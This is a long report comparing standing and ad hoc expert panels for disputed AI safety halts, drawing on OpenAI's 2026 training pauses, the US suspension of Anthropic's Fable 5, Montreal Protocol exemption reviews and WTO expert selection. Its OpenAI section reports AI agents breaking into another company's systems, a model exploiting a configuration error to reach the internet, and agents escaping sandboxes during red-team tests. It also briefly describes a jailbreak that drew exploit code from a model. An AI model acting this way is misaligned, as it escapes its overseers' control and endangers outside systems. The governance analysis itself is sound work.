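# Standing and ad hoc expert panels for ruling on disputed AI safety halts

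## What a disputed halt is and what an idle training run costs

A safety halt is an order to stop training an AI model because someone with authority over the project thinks it would be dangerous to continue. Companies that train the most capable models have halted their own runs, and they decide for themselves when to restart. That decision is harder when several governments run a project together and any one of them may call a halt, because the others may think the halt is a mistake. Someone then has to rule on the dispute quickly, because the computers cost money even when they are idle.

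To rule on disputed halts, governments could appoint a standing panel in advance or pick an ad hoc panel once a dispute has broken out. Both kinds of panel have been used in trade law, environmental treaties, construction, medicine and sport. Nobody has tried either on a jointly run AI project, because no such project exists.

### Training runs, checkpoints and joint labs

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. A frontier training run produces or improves one of the most capable models. It can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

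Training usually has more than one stage. In the first, the model learns to predict text and other data. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Some tasks involve running code or using tools connected to a network, so a model can do damage during RL, before anybody has released it.

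The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume. Engineers need checkpoints anyway, because a run uses so many chips that some hardware is always failing. A halt therefore need not destroy the run. The lab loses some time in restarting, plus the work done since the last checkpoint, which is at most an hour of computing if it saves hourly.

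If the safety concern is about something the model has already learned, such as a tendency to deceive its testers, the latest checkpoint contains the same fault. The lab may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and pay to repeat the training done since then. Checking for the fault also requires chips to run the model, so shutting down the whole data centre would stop the investigation too.

A joint AI lab would be a frontier AI project that several states own and govern. Suppose each member has the right to halt training on safety grounds. A state that fears an accident, and fears being outvoted about one, has little reason to join without this right. The member that uses the right is the halting state. The halt is a contested halt if at least one other member disputes the justification.

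Members could disagree in good faith. When a model gets round a restriction in a test, one engineer may see a badly built test, another a hole in the surrounding software, and a third a worrying disposition in the model. A state could also call a halt in bad faith, to help a national company that competes with the joint lab or to win a concession on something unrelated. Everyone else would find it hard to tell these cases apart on the first day.

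Without a referee, the members have only poor options for ending a disputed halt. If the halt lasts until the halting state withdraws it, every member has a permanent veto over the project. If a majority can lift it, a worried minority loses the right to halt exactly when it needs it. The members can negotiate, but the result may then depend more on who needs the project most than on what the model did. With a referee, a halt can take effect at once and still end if the referee rejects the claim behind it.

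### Panels and rulings

A standing panel is a review body whose members take up their posts before any dispute arises. The parties, or someone acting for them, choose an ad hoc panel for a single dispute after it arises. A compromise is to keep a roster, a list of people vetted in advance, from which the parties draw a panel when they need one.

Appointing a panel in advance saves time and makes it harder to choose panelists who favor one side, because states don't yet know who will call the first contested halt. When states appoint an ad hoc panel, they already know who called the halt, and one side will usually gain from delay. If the halt stays in force until the ruling, the halting state can object to one candidate after another while the chips sit idle. If training continues until the ruling, the other states can delay appointments in the same way.

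Ad hoc selection still has advantages. The parties can look for specialists in the problem at hand, perhaps network intrusion in one dispute and biological weapons in the next, and the reviewers will not have spent years socializing with the lab's staff. A roster keeps some of this flexibility and allows background checks to be completed in advance. But someone must still choose the panel for each dispute and decide on recusal, which is the exclusion of a panel member from a matter because of a conflict of interest.

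Any of these panels could rule twice. In an interim ruling, the panel would quickly decide whether the halt stays in force during its review. In a later full ruling, it would decide whether the safety claim behind the halt was sound. For the interim ruling, the panel needs only a rough idea of whether the claim is true and an estimate of what could go wrong if training continued during the review. The full ruling may need new experiments.

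### Four tests for a panel

The first test is time to a ruling, which has four parts:

time to a ruling = forming the panel + getting the evidence + examining it + deciding

A standing panel reduces the time for the first part to almost zero. It can also shorten the second if its members already hold security clearances and know the lab's systems. It does little to shorten the third, examination. So if examination takes most of the time, a standing panel and an ad hoc panel will finish closer together than one might expect, and much of the case for a standing panel depends on how long the first two parts take.

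The second test is whether the panel is independent of the halting state. This depends partly on who appoints the reviewers, who pays them and who can dismiss them. A reviewer's nationality and hopes of a later job may matter too. The panel also needs some distance from the members who want the run to continue, but the halting state deserves special attention because the panel is judging that state's own claim.

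Reviewers also need access to model evidence, meaning the checkpoints, logs, training data, test results and accounts from staff needed to judge a safety claim about a model. A frontier checkpoint is extremely valuable, and dangerous in the wrong hands, so reviewers would probably have to work on the lab's premises. They may also need material that the lab does not have. For example, if the halting state acted on a secret intelligence report, a panel could read all the lab's logs without learning the reason for the halt.

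The last test is whether the ruling is binding. An advisory ruling can still influence members if they would find it embarrassing to ignore. A binding ruling settles the legal question, but someone still has to switch the chips back on, and if the chips are in the halting state's territory, that person may take orders from that state.

### What a day of waiting costs

The idle cost of a halt is what it costs per day in computing capacity that the lab pays for and does not use:

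idle cost per day = chips × price per chip-hour × 24 × share of chips with no other work

If a halt idles 100,000 chips at an assumed price of 3 dollars per chip-hour, and none are moved to other work, it costs 100,000 × 3 × 24, or 7.2 million dollars a day. Each one-dollar change in the hourly price changes the daily cost by 2.4 million dollars. At 3 dollars per chip-hour, each hour of work lost since the last checkpoint costs 300,000 dollars, which is small compared with a day of waiting.

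A lab that rents its chips keeps paying rent during a halt, so the rent is the right figure for the cost of idle chips. A lab that owns its chips has already paid for them, and it loses the value of the work they could have done in the meantime. The market rent is a reasonable estimate of that loss, though slightly high because idle chips use less electricity.

The last factor makes the most difference. A lab could lower the share by using the chips to serve existing models, run small experiments or test the halted model. The table gives the cost of a halt in millions of dollars, for 100,000 chips at 3 dollars an hour each.

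| Length of halt | All chips idle | Half idle | One tenth idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 21.6 | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| 11 days | 79.2 | 39.6 | 7.9 |
| 14 days | 100.8 | 50.4 | 10.1 |
| 60 days | 432.0 | 216.0 | 43.2 |

Keeping ten full-time experts on a standing panel would cost 5 million dollars a year, assuming 500,000 dollars each, including support. That is less than the cost of one day with every chip idle. If having the panel in place saved ten days of panel formation per dispute, it would pay for itself with one contested halt about every 14 years. The 500,000 dollar figure is a guess, but even if the true figure were several times higher, the panel would still be inexpensive compared with the idle chips.

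The same figures also matter for the interim ruling. Suppose that a two-week review costs 100 million dollars, and that continuing the run would cause 10 billion dollars of harm if the safety claim were true. On expected cost alone, the halt should stay in force whenever the claim has more than a 1% chance of being true. This rule may be too cautious, because a halting state could prolong almost any halt by alleging a large enough harm. A panel would therefore need to set a minimum standard of evidence for the claim before comparing expected costs.

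Delay also does harm that the formula leaves out. If the joint lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival keeps going, an 11-day halt uses up about an eighth of the lead, and a three-month halt uses up all of it. Members who joined to stay ahead will care more about losing the lead than about the bill for the chips. As the days pass, they will press harder to overrule the halt, even if nobody has learned anything new about the model. A member that expects such pressure may hesitate to call a halt.

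### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents, during a test of hacking skill, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed its workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The second pause stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI announced this pause in August without giving its start and end dates.

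The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. OpenAI itself called the halt, produced the evidence for restarting, and ended the halt. In August it had said that it would first run smaller-scale training and evaluations to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

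OpenAI gave no dollar figure for any of this, though it admitted that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, so the idle share in the formula must have been below one.

Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing at the time, better shows how long it can take to examine a safety claim. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. At that level, given the right tools and access, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of test results. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement,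 the company announced that Astra did meet the threshold.

A panel could not easily skip the work in between. Astra had a perfect score on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. All this happened inside one company, which did not have to form a panel or negotiate access. Reviewers in a hurry might have been quicker, since OpenAI was also building safeguards during those weeks and had no deadline. Still, OpenAI took a few days to reach "cannot rule it out" and several weeks to reach "yes", which looks a lot like the difference between an interim and a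 full ruling.

OpenAI has since adopted an internal rule that works like a very fast interim ruling. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A joint lab could copy the default of pausing when in doubt, but probably not the 30-minute limit, which depends on having staff on call who can already see the logs and who answer to the same employer.

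The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at 20 September.

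During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which they run. The Tribune reported that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed. It also said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly modest assurance, and members of a joint lab might dispute whether it was enough to justify restarting.

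Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to dispute it. The company described its tests in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that they had not verified the company's fixes.

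### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In both of its pauses, OpenAI called the halt, bore the cost and judged the evidence. A dispute between two parties arose in June, over models that had already finished training. Although no training run was halted, the case shows what can happen when a government stops something on safety grounds and the developer disagrees.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because it had no way to verify its users' nationality. A US official confirmed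 that the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The reason is less clear. The order cited national security authorities, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware traced the technique to researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The first-hand explanation therefore comes mainly from the company subject to the order, which was partly guessing. A panel would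 have had trouble ruling on the dispute until the government showed its evidence.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Anthropic announced the change and promised to begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that Willison (2026) preserved and dates to 30 June. Bove (2026) rounded the 18 days down in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

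Anthropic changed the safeguard during those 18 days. It worked with the government and trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to The Free Press Journal. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

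If that account is right, the government's own testers thought well even of the safeguards in place when the order arrived. The order could still have been right, because a strong safeguard can have a serious flaw. But the testers' view raises the question of whether the suspension was justified, and CAISI tested only the safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order and would decide when to lift it. As far as the public record shows, no body independent of both the department and Anthropic reviewed the decision.

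## The Montreal Protocol's permanent panels and the methyl bromide exemptions

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out gases that harm the ozone layer, has had expert reviewers for decades. Its 198 parties rely on three standing panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects health and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies how fast industries can stop using the gases and at what cost.

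TEAP also reviews requests for exemptions from states that say they cannot yet do without a banned gas, and advises the other parties on whether each claim is sound. This is the closest any of the three panels comes to ruling on a disputed halt, because one state makes a technical claim in which it has an interest and the others need to know whether to believe it.

### Who sits on TEAP

The panel's rules appear in *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (TEAP), from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. TEAP has about 18 to 22 members, and the goal is for about half to come from developing countries. States nominate members, and the annual Meeting of the Parties appoints them for renewable terms of up to four years. Members serve in a personal capacity, may not also represent a party, and take no instructions from governments or companies.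 But they need a new government nomination for each further term, so they are not completely independent.

TEAP has five technical committees, which cover fire suppression, foams, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. More than 150 volunteers serve on the panel and its committees, as Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens (2026) report in *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*. The treaty's trust fund pays the travel costs of experts from developing countries, while the others usually depend on an employer or a government.

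Members declare their interests every year and report material changes within 30 days. A member may withhold details to protect national security or commercial secrets but must then stay out of all work on related topics. An AI panel with this rule could lose its security-cleared experts. Conflicts of interest include pending job applications but not strong opinions. If discussion fails to settle whether a TEAP member has a conflict, the rest of the panel can exclude that member from the subject by a three-fourths vote, though dismissing someone from the panel altogether takes only two-thirds.

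TEAP and its committees write their reports by consensus and must record minority views. They may not recommend policy or judge "the merit or success of national plans, strategies, or regulations". TEAP can comment on a committee's final report but cannot change it, apart from corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept.

### How a state asks to keep using methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that growers put into soil before planting to kill pests and weeds. Fumigators also use it on stored crops and in buildings. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for treating goods in quarantine or before shipment and for uses that the parties accept as "critical".

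The parties set the criteria for a critical use in 1997. *Decision IX/6* requires a state to determine that losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative. The state must also have kept use and emissions to a minimum, be working on alternatives, and be unable to meet the need from existing stocks. TEAP reviews all of this except the market disruption, which the state judges for itself.

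The methyl bromide committee does most of the examining of "nominations", which are states' formal requests for exemptions. The parties adopted the committee's current schedule in 2004, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 January | The state sends its nomination to the secretariat |
| 7 February | The secretariat forwards it to the committee's co-chairs, who distribute it to a subgroup |
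| 28 February | The subgroup makes initial findings and lists missing information |
| 7 March | The co-chairs send the findings and questions to the state |
| 28 March | The state replies |
| 11 April | The committee meets and sends proposed recommendations to TEAP |
| Early May | TEAP meets and completes its report |
| Mid-May | The secretariat publishes the report |
| Early July | The state can consult the committee during a working meeting of the parties |
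| Early August | The state supplies missing information, or new evidence if it contests the recommendation |
| Late August | The committee reassesses incomplete and contested nominations |
| Early October | The committee's final report reaches the parties through TEAP |

The parties then decide at their annual meeting, usually in October or November, and TEAP's recommendation does not bind them. They prefer to decide by consensus. Sollberger and colleagues report that in July 2026 the treaty's executive secretary noted that a vote would be the first in its history. A determined state can therefore delay a decision that nearly everyone else supports, even though the rules allow a vote.

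The committee needs 11 weeks to reach its first recommendation, but it has the file for only five of them. The state has three weeks to answer questions, and forwarding papers takes another three. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting for meetings. The delay does the applicant little harm because it applies the year before it needs the gas, whereas a joint lab would be paying for idle chips while it waited.

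A light workload does not speed up the process much. In 2024 the committee received one nomination, from Canada, for 2.850 tonnes. It met in Ho Chi Minh City from 11 to 14 March and published an interim recommendation in May, as recorded in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). No member dissented, and Canada got the full amount it requested. The parties' annual meeting still did not open until 28 October.

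### Burden of proof and "unable to assess"

The state that wants the exemption bears the burden of proof. If the committee proposes to refuse or reduce the request, the state can send detailed evidence about its circumstances, and the committee must reassess the nomination. The committee must explain its assumptions and reasoning. When it proposes a cut, it must cite evidence and point to places where alternatives work in similar circumstances. If it treats two countries differently when they asked for the same use, it must explain why.

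When the committee cannot tell whether a nomination meets the criteria, it classifies the nomination as "unable to assess" and explains what information is missing. The state has until early August to supply that information, and the committee reviews the nomination again later that month. A refusal, by contrast, means that the committee had enough information and found the case inadequate.

The committee needs this category because it has no power to compel evidence. It can question the state in writing, hold a teleconference, meet national experts or ask outside specialists for help, and it can draw on its members' knowledge of farming and fumigation. But the state knows far more about its growers, stocks and trials of alternatives. The arrangement is workable because the state holding the evidence also wants the exemption, so it gains nothing from leaving the committee unable to decide.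 If the party with the evidence preferred a deadlock, it could cause one by withholding the evidence.

National law can limit the review too. Canada requested 2.850 tonnes of methyl bromide for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in 2025. For disinfecting soil, the provincial government accepted only mixtures containing methyl bromide. The main chemical alternatives were ruled out over groundwater concerns, although TEAP noted that the methyl bromide mixtures also carried groundwater warnings. Canada also cited the cost and difficulty of expanding soil-free growing. The committee urged Canada to consider the alternatives if feasible, but it may not judge national regulations, so it took the restriction as given.

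This may be sensible in a treaty among sovereign states, but it lets a government help create the circumstances that justify its own request. A panel with the same limits could assess whether a state's evidence supported its claim, but not whether the state's own rules had caused the problem.

### The dispute of 2003 and 2004

The first round of exemption requests went badly. For 2005, when the ban took effect in developed countries, countries filed more than 140 nominations for a total of 18,704 tonnes of methyl bromide. The United States requested 10,754 tonnes, more than all the others combined.

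The Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) gives the chronology. Nominations were due by 15 February 2003. The committee met in Cape Town in March, TEAP met in May, and the parties discussed the interim findings in July. States sent more information on 10 September. The committee held an extra session in Brussels from 22 to 24 September and issued a supplementary report in October. The parties met in Nairobi in November but did not settle the exemptions.

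States then had until 31 January 2004 to send more information. The committee met from 10 to 12 February, and a smaller group from TEAP met over the next two days. The parties held their first extraordinary meeting, in Montreal, from 24 to 26 March, more than 13 months after the original deadline. They granted exemptions for one year only.

The experts were fairly quick. In September they were in session 12 days after the states' submissions, and in February TEAP's meeting ended two weeks after the evidence deadline. They were volunteers from many countries and had a large number of nominations to review. They already knew the files, and the meetings were probably arranged in advance, so a new dispute might have taken longer. Even so, a standing panel can evidently meet within days of receiving evidence. Most of the 13 months were spent on further rounds of evidence and on waiting for the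 parties to meet and agree.

Part of the trouble was that the parties had not agreed on what "economically feasible" meant. A TEAP task force on agricultural economics had proposed a threshold of $24 per kilogram, weighted by how much ozone the gas destroys, but the parties accepted neither the number nor the approach. The committee and TEAP asked for guidance, but in the meantime they had to judge claims without an agreed definition.

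Governments also wanted to know how the committee reached its recommendations and whether it took each country's circumstances into account. At the extraordinary meeting, the parties ordered a review of the committee's procedures, membership and conflict-of-interest forms. A working group of the parties took up the review in Geneva from 10 to 12 July 2004.

Of the committee's 39 members, 27 came from developed countries and 11 had served for more than ten years. Eight were from the United States, the largest applicant for exemptions, and five of those worked for its Environmental Protection Agency or Department of Agriculture. Two members worked for fumigation businesses. Members had to leave all discussion of a nomination if they had helped to develop it or had a financial or professional interest in the result. The co-chairs kept the members' disclosure forms.

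The procedures that the parties adopted later in 2004 gave nominating states the timetable and the right to reassessment described above. They also gave the parties more control over the committee's methods. The committee often relies on standard presumptions, such as how much gas a typical treatment needs. It must now state these openly and get the parties' approval for them each year, and it must set a presumption aside if a state shows that its circumstances are different.

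This makes the committee more predictable and its reasoning easier to challenge. It also gives the governments that apply for exemptions a say in the rules for assessing their applications. The parties left the form of the conflict-of-interest declaration for further discussion. Detailed guidelines on disclosure and recusal came eight years later, in the Ozone Secretariat's text of *Decision XXIV/8*, which calls it essential to avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

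### Requests, approvals and hidden stocks

Requests fell steeply after the first round. The table uses TEAP's figures for developed countries, in tonnes.

| Year of use | Requested | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% |
| 2020 | 34 | 34 | 100% |

The approved amounts reflect the parties' bargaining as well as the committee's advice, so the table does not show how closely the parties followed that advice. For 2005, the parties approved 9,553 of the 10,754 tonnes the United States requested and 4,393 of the European Community's 5,754. Japan got all 748 tonnes it requested. The experts and the parties evidently cut some requests, but not deeply.

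The approvals for 2005 look generous in light of stock figures disclosed later. Countries were supposed to use existing stocks before producing or importing more methyl bromide, but according to the Ozone Secretariat, no information on stocks was available in the 2003 round. In September 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency published figures showing that American companies had held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the whole US exemption for 2005.

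The United States might still have needed new production. Private companies owned the stocks and may have held some for other countries or for exempt uses. The parties had also expected countries to cover part of their exemptions from stocks. Still, the committee was asked to check a condition without the main fact it needed, which the US government published more than two years after the extraordinary meeting.

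Countries also used less methyl bromide than the parties had authorised. The seven applicants in TEAP's accounts for 2005, counting the European Union as one, reported using about 11,500 tonnes under exemptions totalling about 16,000. Growers may have needed less than their governments claimed. Some may also have drawn on old stocks, since the American inventory fell by about 3,000 tonnes between 2004 and 2005. TEAP similarly notes that the long decline in requests does not by itself prove that growers switched to alternatives.

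By 2024 the exemption process had little work left. Canada's request was 26% below what the parties had approved for the previous year, and it aimed to stop requesting exemptions by 2026. The parties still reappointed the committee's leaders in November 2025, co-chair Marta Pizano for another four years and her colleague Ian Porter for another two, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

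When the committee reported to the parties in July 2026, it concentrated on quarantine and pre-shipment uses, which need no critical-use exemption. TEAP published a separate volume on nominations in 2024, but the later volumes listed in its *OEWG 48 2026 Progress Report* (2026) cover funding and emissions of another gas, which suggests that the long series of exemptions has ended or nearly ended.

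### Experts with a stake in the answer

People who know whether an industry can give up a chemical have often worked in that industry, or been paid to regulate or advise it. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*, which publishes members' declarations, gives examples. Co-chair Bella Maranion works full time for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which also pays for her participation. Ray Gluckman, a refrigeration consultant, has advised governments, trade associations and individual companies. Pizano has worked for UN agencies that help countries replace methyl bromide.

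These interests can bias members in different directions. A fumigator may underrate the alternatives to methyl bromide, while a consultant who helps farmers switch may overrate them. One member's declaration on the Ozone Secretariat's website describes leading a research team that works partly on alternatives for quarantine uses. The rules allow such interests and aim for a balanced membership. The 2004 procedures require substantive practical experience, since someone who has never treated a field may not know why a method that worked in a trial fails on a farm.

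Enforcement is the weak point, because members report their own interests and colleagues who may work with them for years decide whether to exclude them. Nobody withdrew from the methyl bromide assessment in the 2024 round. That may have been right, since the only request was a small one from Canada and the committee had no Canadian member, but it is little evidence of whether the rule would hold in a harder case.

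Long service adds to the difficulty. Nine of the committee's 18 members in 2024 had been on the much larger committee of 2004. Few people could match their knowledge of the subject, but members who have worked together for 20 years may find it awkward to challenge one another, and states might reasonably wonder whether newcomers can change the committee's views.

Governments have kept using TEAP despite such doubts, probably partly because its role is limited. It advises on whether a use has an alternative or what a phase-out will cost, and leaves the political choice to the parties. A government can therefore accept its technical findings without committing to act on them. This makes cooperation easier, but it also makes TEAP's good reputation weak evidence of how states would treat a panel whose rulings bound them.

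### Temporary bodies and unexpected emissions

TEAP can set up a temporary body when the parties ask a question that its committees cannot handle alone. The panel's co-chairs can nominate the members, in consultation with their governments, and TEAP appoints them. The body normally lasts no more than a year, and the parties must approve any longer term. The standing panel can in effect create an ad hoc one from people it already knows, adding outsiders where it lacks expertise.

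In November 2025, for example, the parties requested a study of the treaty's fund for developing countries, and a task force reported in May 2026. Its members, listed in TEAP (2026), included committee co-chairs and members, TEAP's senior experts, and independent consultants from Uganda and Grenada. The task force estimated that the fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029.

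Governments disagreed about the figure, which is unsurprising because some would pay and others would receive. Kuwait had warned of conflicts of interest and bias on the task force before it began work. In July 2026 the United States complained that the task force's scenarios were "maximalist", while several developing countries wanted it to include more costs. After a week of argument, the two sides still agreed on a list of further work for the same task force. This suggests that both had a fair amount of trust in the process, or at least that neither saw a better alternative.

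Six months is reasonable for a funding study, but we can learn little from it about how TEAP handles surprises. The best-known surprise involved CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration and insulating foam. The treaty had ended its production worldwide by 2010, apart from limited exemptions. In May 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years, which pointed to illegal production.

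At their next annual meeting, in November, the parties asked TEAP and the Scientific Assessment Panel to look into it. A TEAP task force produced a preliminary report in the spring of 2019 and a final one that September, 16 months after the scientists' announcement. The task force concluded that new production of CFC-11 for foam was the most likely explanation. The two panels already existed, but the parties did not formally ask for their help until nearly six months after the announcement.

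The environmental group NRDC has compared that episode with a more recent discrepancy in emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Atmospheric measurements imply far more HFC-23 than countries' reports and TEAP's estimates can account for. The parties requested reports on this in 2023 and an update in 2024. When the two panels presented their updated reports in November 2025, their main conclusions had not changed, and the unexplained gap was still between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes.

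Both panels stood by their methods and told delegates that more information about particular plants and processes would be very helpful, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. One delegation wanted the next update to look specifically at eastern China, where a discrepancy had appeared around 2015. The parties dropped the reference after others objected to naming a region, and asked the panels for another update by November 2026. In the decision on the Ozone Secretariat's website, the parties also invited states with HCFC-22 factories to explain by the end of February, "on a voluntary basis", how they estimate their emissions, if they had not already done so.

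## WTO disputes: experts chosen case by case, and a permanent group left unused

A government that bans an import on safety grounds is in a similar position to a state that halts a training run. Both claim that something is dangerous, other states bear much of the cost, and some of those states suspect a commercial motive. The World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on disputes between its members over such bans, but it has no standing body of scientists like TEAP. Each dispute goes to a new panel, normally of three people with a background in trade law or policy, who may then have to find scientists to advise them. One dispute therefore often requires two ad hoc selections.

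The WTO also created two standing bodies to help settle disputes. One has not functioned since December 2019, and the other had received no cases as of 2009.

### How a panel finds its experts

Article 13 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* lets a panel consult experts and seek information from any source it thinks appropriate. Under Article 11.2 of the WTO's food-safety agreement, a panel should seek expert advice when a dispute involves scientific or technical issues. The panel chooses the experts after consulting the parties.

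The parties may disagree about whether experts are necessary. When Mexico challenged Costa Rica's restrictions on Mexican avocados, Costa Rica argued that the dispute was mainly legal and did not call for experts, while Mexico considered it fundamentally scientific. The panelists decided to get advice because they lacked the expertise to assess the facts, according to the WTO's index of its case law.

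The dispute over hormone-treated beef illustrates the rest of the process. The European Communities (EC), now the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO found that the EC had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The EC kept the ban, so the two countries got permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. After paying for 17 studies, the EC adopted a new ban in 2003, permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five. It argued that the retaliation now had to end. A new panel needed scientists to help it decide whether the EC's evidence justified the new ban.

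The WTO appeal ruling in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) describes how the panel chose its experts. On 25 November 2005 the panel adopted a procedure for consulting experts. It asked three international bodies for names: the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards; JECFA, the expert committee that assesses the risks those standards address; and the International Agency for Research on Cancer. Eleven of the people they suggested were interested and available. The panel sent their details to the parties and asked for any "compelling reasons" to reject them.

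The parties disagreed so much about these eleven that the panel asked them for more names. That brought the total to 71, of whom 40 were available and 35 sent a CV and information about possible conflicts of interest. At least one party objected to every candidate but one. The parties objected to some for allegedly lacking expertise or being too close to a disputing government, and to others for having worked with JECFA, taken money from drug companies or helped to approve one of the hormones.

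On 24 March 2006 the panel named six experts. It had excluded people involved in public advocacy and people with close links to drug companies or to the officials who made hormone policy, but it allowed scientists who had worked on JECFA's assessments. The panel refused the EC's request to drop two of the six. The experts then answered the panel's questions in writing and attended a meeting where the panel and the parties could question them further.

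The parties could object to candidates but not veto them. If each party had held a veto, the panel might have ended up with one expert. An ad hoc panel on a disputed halt would need the same rule to protect against delay.

### Why panels consult individuals

A panel can get advice more formally by setting up an expert review group under Appendix 4 of the WTO's rules. The group's members write a joint report on a factual question. No panel had set one up by August 2022, according to the WTO's index.

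The first hormones panel, in the 1990s, consulted experts individually rather than as a group because it wanted a range of opinions. This makes sense if the panel needs to know how far experts disagree, which a joint report can hide. A group also has to show the parties a draft and consider their comments, which adds another round to the proceedings.

Appendix 4 also restricts who can serve. Officials of the disputing governments cannot join a group. Citizens of the disputing states can join only if the parties jointly agree, or in exceptional circumstances when the panel cannot find the necessary expertise elsewhere. TEAP has no such limit. A WTO panel that consults experts individually can write its own rules in consultation with the parties. In the first hormones case, the experts included nationals of all the disputing parties.

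In the second case, the EC asked for an expert review group, but the panel again chose individual experts. Neither kind of advice binds a panel, which may give an individual expert's answer no weight, and a group's report is "advisory only". But panelists who cannot check the science themselves may find it hard to disagree with experts who can, and the 2008 appeal ruling acknowledged that experts could play a decisive role in such cases.

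### The 2008 ruling on independence

The panel relied on answers from the two experts the EC wanted to exclude, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, and its March 2008 report went against the EC's ban. The EC appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeals tribunal, which ruled in October 2008 that the panel should not have consulted either man.

Under the Appellate Body's test, a panel must not appoint an expert if there are "justifiable doubts" about the person's independence or impartiality. The panel must judge this objectively, on the correct facts. A disclosed interest does not automatically disqualify an expert.

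Several of the EC's complaints failed this test. Boobis had received money from drug companies, but the EC produced no evidence linking them to veterinary drugs or to the six hormones. Boisseau had spoken in favour of the hormones' safety before the French Senate in 1996, but he was discussing their medical use. His conflict-of-interest statement was poor, because it declared that he had no conflict as a former civil servant and did not mention JECFA. The Appellate Body said that the panel, not Boisseau, should decide whether he had a conflict, but it accepted the disclosure because his CV included the missing information.

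The two men's work for JECFA was more serious. Boisseau was a member when JECFA evaluated all six hormones, and Boobis took part in evaluating four. Boisseau chaired the 1999 session, which reassessed three of the hormones and recommended acceptable daily intakes for them, and Boobis was one of its two rapporteurs. Much of the EC's case was that JECFA's assessments relied on old data or unsuitable methods.

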